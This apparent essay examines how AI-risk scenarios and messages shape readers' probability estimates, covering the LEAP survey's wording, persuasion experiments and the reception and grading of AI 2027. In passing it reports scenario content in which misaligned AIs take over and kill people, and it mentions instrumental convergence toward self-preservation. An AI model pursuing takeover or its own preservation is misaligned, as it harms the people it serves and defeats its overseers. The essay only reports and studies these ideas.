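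Their point about repetition is not very persuasive. People give probabilities to elections and wars, which nobody can rerun either, and some of these estimates are still better than others. Kent was estimating the probability of an invasion that could happen only once. Human choices are a harder problem. A government told that strict climate policy has a 20% probability may treat it as unrealistic, even though the probability depends partly on what that government decides. One solution is to give probabilities that assume no new policies. This would suit the UK government's AI scenarios, which already leave out any action by the UK government.

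Schneider was right that other people would supply the missing probabilities. Also in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probability range for warming in *Science*. They treated the panel's emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that the world would warm by between 1.7 and 4.9°C from 1990 to 2100 if governments took no action to limit warming. This result depends on which scenarios the panel happened to include, so equal weighting isn't neutral. If the panel had added ten more high-emissions scenarios, the expected warming would have risen without any new evidence about the climate.

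A reader who gives each of the UK's five AI scenarios a probability of 20% is mistaken. The experts chose those five partly because they differed from one another, so a fairly ordinary future and a very strange one each have one scenario.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Readers who don't weight scenarios equally may treat one of them as the default. About a decade after the dispute in *Nature*, climate modellers adopted four new pathways. Each has a number, in watts per square metre, for how strongly human activity would be heating the planet in 2100. RCP8.5, the highest, combines a large population and slow technological progress with heavy coal use, and it produces nearly 5°C of warming by the end of the century.

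The pathways came without probabilities, and many researchers and journalists came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were where the world was heading without new climate policies. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading. They wrote that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Existing policies, they thought, would lead to around 3°C of warming. They also warned that the label could encourage defeatism by making disaster look like the expected outcome.

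Readers weren't entirely to blame for treating RCP8.5 as business as usual, since the 2011 paper that described it in detail called it a relatively conservative business-as-usual case. The IPCC's next major report said more carefully that emissions without additional efforts to limit them would lie between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. But a researcher comparing "action" with "no action" could easily pick the lowest pathway and the highest.

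Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later in 2020 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, and argued that it was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on how Schwalm's team treated emissions from land use, and that RCP8.5 overstated carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Schwalm's team stood by its view.

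The two sides were partly answering different questions. A pathway can match total emissions up to 2020, or even 2050, and still be very unlikely to describe 2100. AI scenarios could cause the same confusion. If the events that *AI 2027* describes for 2025 and 2026 turn out roughly right, readers will be tempted to treat the rest as the default future, although its authors were less confident about the later parts.

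Kent's office tried to prevent a similar problem during the Cold War, when it had to publish tables showing how another country might divide its future nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The report's text contained suitable warnings, but someone might copy the tables without them. Kent's colleagues therefore printed a notice in red across each table, forbidding anyone to use it without the full cautionary text. AI scenarios could carry a similar notice on the charts and timelines that people are most likely to share.

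### What is the percentage a percentage of?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

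The institute first reported the answers as probabilities. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, originally said that experts "give a 28% chance of a slow-progress scenario". The rapid scenario got 23%, leaving 49% for the moderate one. But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, as quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critical post on the same forum.

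A scenario can be the best match without coming true. Suppose that by 2030 AI has done everything in the rapid scenario except cure cancer. The rapid scenario is still closer to reality than the other two, so panelists should choose it, even though one of its main claims would be false. An expert could therefore give it a 30% chance of being the best match but only a 5% chance of being entirely right. Likewise, the critical post argues that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, yet an expert who expected less still had to choose it. A member of the institute's staff replied that the panelists understood this and that the question wasn't designed to measure extreme possibilities.

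The survey also asked for a share of votes, which isn't a probability. Imagine two experts who both answer 23% for the rapid scenario. Ann is certain that progress will be moderate but hard to classify, so that 23% of panelists will call it rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that none will, so the share he expects on average is also 23%. Ben therefore sees a 23% chance that most panelists will choose the rapid scenario, while Ann sees no chance of that. Readers can't detect this difference from the two answers alone. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

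The institute quickly accepted the criticism about the best match and promised to revise the report. After further discussion of the vote shares, it reworded both the report and the forum announcement. In the corrected version, which the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, experts on average expect 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario as the one the world "most closely mirrors". This is much harder to read than "a 23% chance", but it describes what the experts were asked.

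Even the corrected figure is an average of forecasts from experts who disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that about half of the variation in forecasts across the survey came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average of 23% could mean that most experts gave about 23%, or that some gave 5% and others 60%.

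The new wording describes the old answers accurately, but those answers still aren't probabilities, because the experts never gave any for these scenarios. In a later round, published in June 2026, the institute asked the panel for timelines on the rapid scenario.

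## Tests of how AI-risk messages change estimates

Several groups have tested whether messages about AI risk change people's minds. In most of these studies, people said how dangerous they thought AI was, read or watched something alarming, and then answered again. The messages were mostly arguments, news items and talks, and they had few of the dates and characters found in a long scenario. But these studies are more relevant than experiments with restaurant reviews or murder stories because their messages are about AI.

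### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again.

The main poll in this project, which AI Impacts calls "small and scrappy", had 500 respondents. Roughly 100 (20%) raised their estimate, 75 (15%) lowered it and the other 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, but the difference between the number who raised their estimate and the number who lowered it could be chance. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates, so some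 of the average rise may have nothing to do with the arguments.

People answered by typing in a text box, moving a slider or choosing a button for a range, and the format affected the results. People using the slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Someone who meant 30% both times might leave the slider at 30 and then at 33, which would count as a rise. People using the buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Two of the buttons were for "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. To average the button answers, AI Impacts used roughly the geometric mean of each range, so the 5–25% button counted as about 11% rather than its midpoint of 15%.

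In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose overall. The first poll had only 40 people, and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw counterarguments. Still, the result resembles Hirt and Markman's finding that explaining a second outcome makes people less sure of the first.

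Articles and videos from well-known outlets produced larger rises. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested seven of them on 350 Americans, 50 per item. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The Observatory's results for probability don't fit well with its suggestion that people respond more to outlets they trust. The largest rise followed an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and one of the two smallest followed another article in the same magazine. A Fox News video had about the same effect as an item from *The Economist*, although more people trusted *The Economist*. With 50 people per item, many of these differences could be due to chance. The study also had no control group, so people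 may have raised their answers partly because they could guess what the survey was about.

One experiment did have a control group and asked about likelihood. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (existential risk) describes this Oxford master's project, which involved 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article was fearful, one was hopeful and one moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised ratings of existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least, and estimates of its likelihood within 5 and 10 years followed the same order. On a 7-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

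Readers found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect. They may have had good reason to see more danger after reading it, because it left out the safety efforts that the hopeful article described. The project used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the project tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

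### Ratings of danger

The largest tests used ratings instead of percentages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

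The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that was too small to distinguish from chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The rises in the third experiment were about 6% of the length of the shorter scale and 3% of the longer one.

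The capability question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes probability with possibility. Someone who learns that AI could help make a bioweapon, but doesn't expect it to, might reasonably give a higher rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The article's main text reports that the existential-risk headlines did not consistently change likelihood ratings for immediate harms, but it doesn't report their effect on likelihood ratings for existential harms, so readers can't tell whether the headlines made people think a catastrophe was more likely or only that AI was more capable of causing one.

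In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, as the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't.

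The results for fear of humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to a takeover scenario, were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which could have hidden a small change. They also asked different questions about safety testing, so part of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the change in questions.

In the main part of the study, another 718 people read neutral articles about AI that either did or didn't attribute human characteristics to it. The wording made little or no difference to their views. So changing "the AI wants" to "the system optimizes for" probably won't make a scenario much less alarming.

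### A nearer date

An early date in an AI scenario may not make readers more worried than a late one, although critics often object to the dates. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and a control group received no date.

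Taken together, the three groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. But people who read an early date were generally no more concerned than those who read a late one. The messages didn't change support for retraining, universal basic income or limits on automation.

UC Merced's longer account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The second statement fits the study's abstract better. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. They ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away.

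If people react to catastrophes in the same way, giving a story an early date to make it feel urgent may reduce its credibility as much as it adds urgency. However, the experiment was about jobs, and a date on its own may affect people differently from a date in a story.

### Newcomers and experts

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

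Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore answer 60% and still think the overall chance is 20%. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but it depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Heard before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
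|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People answered by choosing one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so a newcomer who went from 59% to 61% would be recorded as rising 20 points, while one who went from 41% to 59% would be recorded as not changing. The newcomers' average rise of 12 points is equivalent to nine of the 15 moving up by about one range each.

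The decline from newcomers to experts is much better supported than the experts' fall, which comes from two people. If each of the ten experts had the same 22% chance of moving up as people who had heard a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of them did. Kestin and Soares call the result tentative and suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

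There was no control group, and people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their average estimate was already about 50%, compared with 16% among AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. Some attendees may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who stayed for the second may have been more persuaded. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This is strong evidence that estimates tended to rise, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused the increase.

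Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. They were about a tenth of those invited. Each received one of four readings at random:

- a summary of worries about AI's goals by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- an older warning about several technologies by Bill Joy
- a vivid excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
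- a WIRED news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and did not differ reliably by text. When Field asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and another objected to naive extrapolation from a graph.

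Field thinks the result may show that experts have stable views that are hard to change. But the study could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Hoes and Gilardi needed samples of thousands to show that their headlines moved ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Field's experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a vivid scenario persuades experts more than a news article does.

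The experts at Harvard said they already knew the arguments that AI could destroy humanity. Field's participants knew machine learning, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. If people change their estimates whenever an argument is new to them, many of Field's participants should have changed theirs, as the Harvard newcomers did. Perhaps a reading of under five minutes was too short, or perhaps people who work on AI think of objections more quickly.

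Ashkinaze and colleagues' randomized experiment on science funding also found a larger effect among people who knew little about the topic. In that group, the personal story scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on closeness than the expert-written one, compared with 0.16 among everyone else.

People new to AI risk have a good reason to change their estimates more than others do, since more of the arguments are new to them. But they also know fewer objections, so a bad argument would probably change their estimates more too. A large change among newcomers is therefore not evidence that a message is accurate.

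Fewer readers may also be new to the idea of AI risk now. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, which ask people to name three events that could cause human extinction, the share who mentioned AI before seeing any material rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023. The Observatory has since reported that awareness seems to be rising faster than in the previous two years. If so, the studies from 2023 and 2024 may overstate how much today's readers would change their estimates.

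### Who moves, and on which measure

| Study | Message | Measure | Average change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One argument | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points | Own earlier answer |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | Probability of extinction from AI | +4 to +11 points | Own earlier answer |
| Kestin and Soares | Event of about an hour | Probability of extinction or disempowerment, if AI companies are unimpeded | +6 points | Own earlier answer |
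| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.25 to +0.28 | People who saw no headlines |
| Menon and Zhang (UC Merced) | A date for job-threatening AI | Concern about unemployment | Small rise, no larger for early dates | People given no date |
| Field | One reading | Agreement with nine statements | No reliable change | Own earlier answer and other texts |

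The three studies that report average changes in probability all found rises, of 1 to 11 percentage points. In the two that report how many people changed their answers, more than 60% gave the same answer both times. An average rise of 6 points can therefore result from a large change in a third of the audience and none in the rest. None of the three had a no-message control group, so their averages include any change caused by answering the same question twice.

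Studies that ask people whether they have changed their minds can show a much larger effect than studies that ask for an estimate before and after. In a pilot by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% then said they were more concerned. In AI Impacts' main poll, only 20% gave a higher number the second time. The two studies used different material, but people who have just read a warning may also be inclined to say that it made them more concerned.

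Concern can also change while estimates of probability stay the same, so results about one may not apply to the other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health raises public concern about AI more than hearing about extinction does.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read an AI scenario with or without a disclaimer and then asked them how probable its events were. Nor does anyone seem to have compared the probability estimates of people who read an AI scenario with those of people who read a plain analysis of the same content. The trial of letters from 2050 compared stories with lists, but it was about climate change.

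*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 members of a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. This group had to decide whether to order a strike, and 38% did. All participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. Those who had considered the crisis gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the control group. For example, they put the chance of a robust mutual pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13% in the control group.

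The frightening scenario seems to have made people more optimistic about cooperation, perhaps because it reminded them how much both countries had to lose. The evidence is weak, since the combined result for the four questions was only just distinguishable from chance. The pilot also didn't measure how likely participants thought the crisis was, and it included neither a disclaimer nor an analysis for comparison.

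*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of how stories about individual victims affect the perception of AI risks. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from real news reports. But the study compared stories with each other, not with an analysis.

In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered at Cornell in June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology replacing human labour, technology complementing it, or an unrelated economic idea, and to measure their expectations about jobs and incomes. The trial doesn't include a scenario or vary a disclaimer, so it also won't show how a disclaimer changes what readers infer from a scenario.

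The missing experiment would need a large sample because people's estimates of AI risk differ so much. In AI Impacts' polls the average was 24% and the median 11%, so some people gave very high answers. If estimates typically vary by about 28 points around their average, researchers would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect of a disclaimer. Asking for an estimate before the reading as well would reduce the number needed. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than enough people for such a test, so paying participants is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Getting them all to finish a scenario as long as *AI 2027* would be harder.

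## How two published AI scenarios were read

No experiment has shown how a disclaimer affects readers of an AI scenario, but two scenarios have drawn enough attention to leave a public record of how people read them. The title of *AI 2027* started an argument that was still going a year and a half later. Within days of the Citrini memo's publication in February 2026, economists and journalists were discussing whether it had helped push down the stock market.

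### The forecasts behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, according to a forecast history the AI Futures Project later compiled. Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2031. The two men kept the published story set in 2027, although both thought AGI would more likely than not arrive later.

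A careful reader could have found out most of this. The first footnote described the scenario as "something like our mode" and put the authors' medians somewhat later, as a commenter pointed out under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. A separate forecast on the website gave medians for Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic, but apparently not for Kokotajlo, who had announced his on social media. Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in the foreword to the PDF edition that "much of this is guesswork", but they give neither a modal year nor a median there. The modal year was in the scenario's title, but readers had to look for the lead author's median.

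The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column from launch week, also quotes Kokotajlo giving the date without the qualification. He says "We predict" that AIs will be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". He has since said that he explained the difference between his mode and his median in that interview, but someone who read only the quotation would reasonably infer that he thought 2027 was more likely than not. The columnist called the work both a "forecast scenario" and rigorously researched science fiction in the same sentence, so readers could take it as either.

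### The argument over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on social media that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said his forecast had been later than 2027 when the team published, and was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, objected that people who call something *AI 2027* and then expect 2030 should change the name. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also criticized the title.

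Krishnan had a point, because people repeat titles, and most of those who do never see the first footnote. A year in the title also suggests that the authors expect the event that year, because readers assume an unnecessary detail was included for a reason. But Krishnan's account made Kokotajlo's change of mind look larger than it was, since Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030 from 2028, not from 2027.

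Marcus had earlier called the scenario a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Dismissing the text as fiction fits a little awkwardly with holding its authors to the date. Perhaps he meant that they had presented fiction as a forecast, in which case both complaints could be fair.

On 22 November the team added its note about modal and median years to the foreword. The note settled what the authors had believed, but the title remained in dispute. In a later discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that he had shaken his head at the title because it gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team had chosen it with a survey. His own first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like" and his third "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only the third would have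 been better.

Another participant thought the title would hardly matter. If AI has obviously stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, they argued, nobody will hold the year against the team, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have prevented criticism. This seems right about how critics will judge the team, but two years matter to a reader deciding when to retrain or how much to save.

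Lifland defended the title's effect more than its accuracy. He told AXRP that the name had contributed to people focusing on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that some had fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. Overall, though, he thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon, which was roughly the team's intended message.

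Whether that is a good defence depends on what readers expected beforehand. Someone who had expected AGI in 2060 and came away expecting it in 2027 would have gone from 29 years later than Lifland's median to 4 years earlier, which is much closer to his view. Someone who had already expected it in 2031 and made the same mistake would have moved away from his view. Policymakers and journalists who follow AI closely are more likely than the general public to be in the second position.

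### What the newspapers compared

The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. The *Irish Examiner* began its report by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with a list of errors in coverage by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*.

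The main error was comparing different kinds of estimates. Reporters compared the old modal year, 2027, with either Kokotajlo's new median or the new model's output when its settings were at their medians. The modal years and the medians had both moved later, but by less than this comparison suggested.

| Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
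| Median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Old mode against new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |

(The modal years for early 2026 come from Lifland's interview with AXRP. The changes treat a bare year as the middle of that year.)

The team called the comparison wrong "but tricky", because it had not prominently shown its old medians or its new mode. This divides the blame fairly, since a reporter on a deadline would find a year in the title when looking for the old forecast and a median when looking for the new one.

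Another mistake was easier to fix. The new model's website opened with results based on Lifland's settings. A label beside the graph identified them as Lifland's, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo. The team changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings so that people who ignored the label would no longer be misled. Changing the default is a good remedy when readers overlook a label, but it isn't available to an author whose story has to take place in a particular year.

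The coverage also got the ending wrong. *Inc*'s headline had the expert predicting that AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the story the AIs kill people in 2030. The authors were much less sure of those deaths than of the AIs' rise to power. Lifland told AXRP that when they wrote the story, many of them had put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone if it took over close to 50%, and that his own figure was now below 50%. The AIs might spare people because they would have so much industry by then that keeping humans alive would take very little of it, and because they might care about humans slightly. Almost nobody argued about how likely the deaths were, perhaps because they weren't mentioned in the title.

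These articles appeared two months after the team added its note, but they don't show that the note was useless. A list of errors leaves out journalists who understood the note, because the authors had nothing to correct in their articles. The record also doesn't show how the same newspapers would have covered the same model that January without the note, and their headlines might have been worse.

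### titotal's critique

In 2025, the blogger titotal published the most detailed criticism of the dates, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". It focused on the forecast of when AI would be able to code as well as the best humans, which relied partly on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4. Infinitely many doublings would then take 50 months in total, so the model reaches any target within about four years. titotal objected that the forecast therefore depends heavily on this assumed acceleration and surprisingly little on what AIs can do today.

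Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had adjusted the model in response. He also credited Peter Johnson, who had pointed out problems earlier. But he rejected titotal's arguments that this kind of forecasting had little value. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July. The AI Futures Project attributes the change partly to corrections to the model.

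How much this damaged the scenario depends on whether its date came from the model. The team wrote the story and the forecasts side by side, though many readers had assumed that the model produced the date. Lifland said the estimates of computing power went more or less directly into the story, and the takeoff forecast influenced the order and spacing of some milestones. The forecasts of dates and speed, however, were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". Kokotajlo has said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

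A flaw in the model is therefore weaker evidence against the date than it would be if the model had produced the date. Likewise, a reader who trusted the date because it seemed to come from a model trusted it too much. A sentence at the top of the forecast explaining how it related to the story would have helped both kinds of reader, probably more than another statement that the future is uncertain.

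*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed the critique's substance but objected to the word "bad" in its title. One commenter replied that the title was the best place to lower the scenario's standing with people who read only titles, if that was the aim.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's claims about 2025 with what had happened. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative claims to be on track.

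The results behind the average varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were closer together than in the scenario, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

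The result also depended on how the team averaged. It grouped the predictions by category because nearly half of them were about computing power. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. Progress on coding time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the expected pace, depending on whether the comparison used a central path from the original model or the path on the team's published graph, which contained an error. The team deserves credit for choosing the less flattering average, but authors who grade their own work always have choices like these.

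By August the estimate had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his summary figure. The rise may be partly because they stopped grading the older predictions, including the very inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. They recorded two clear misses. Public attention to AI had not grown as predicted on the survey they used, and China had not merged its AI companies' efforts as it does in the story.

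Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate. He relied on the team's own estimate of 70–90% for the scenario's overall pace, so his ranking is not an independent check of that number. He also compared revenue, where the scenario's figure was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

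Grading a text against events does not necessarily treat it as a prediction. A reader could count how many of the inventions in a novel set in 2026 actually exist that year, and the novelist would not be at fault for the rest. A low grade counts against an author only if the author claimed that the events would happen.

The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2027* as a prediction, describing its contents as "concrete, falsifiable predictions". *AI 2040* also uses the words "we predicted", and the project wrote in its blog post announcing that scenario that it had now "tried out both forecasting and planning". Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Plan A "isn't another prediction", which implies that *AI 2027* was one. Lifland called *AI 2027* "a predictive scenario" on AXRP.

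However, the team mostly used the grade as a measurement. It writes down a detailed path, waits, estimates how fast the world is moving along it, and revises the forecast to match. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario can be useful for this purpose even if it is too fast throughout.

The 65% score is hard to interpret without knowing what the authors expected. The scenario reaches AGI roughly two and a half years after publication. Kokotajlo's median, taken as the middle of 2028, was three and a quarter years after publication, which implies about 77% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's, in the middle of 2031, implies about 40%. These figures are crude because progress in the scenario speeds up over time, but they suggest that progress as of February was a bit slower than Kokotajlo had expected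 and much faster than Lifland had. A reader who took the story as the authors' central forecast would have concluded that both had overestimated the speed of AI progress.

### Back to 2027

The team's forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave three reasons: progress in AI coding was faster, the use of coding agents was growing rapidly, and some AI company researchers whom the team respected kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. In the table, an automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced milestone, at which the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs.

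| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

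The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who write in the subtitle that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "After All". They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

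The report that most changed Lifland and colleagues' minds came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By Lifland and colleagues' reckoning, this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast, made by Kokotajlo in August, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

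The earlier grades averaged many measures and the new figure covers only one, so the pace did not necessarily rise from 65% to over 100% in nine months. The new figure also rests largely on an estimate for a single company, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the post might contain errors. Still, within a year of Krishnan's advice to rename the scenario *AI 2030*, the new figure had weakened the case for doing so.

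Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later by about two and a half years and then most of the way back, all within 19 months. Readers who had heeded the authors' statement that they were highly uncertain would have expected changes of about that size, but those who remembered only "2027" would have thought the authors discredited in January and vindicated in November, although the scenario hadn't changed.

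### The Citrini memo and the fall in the Dow

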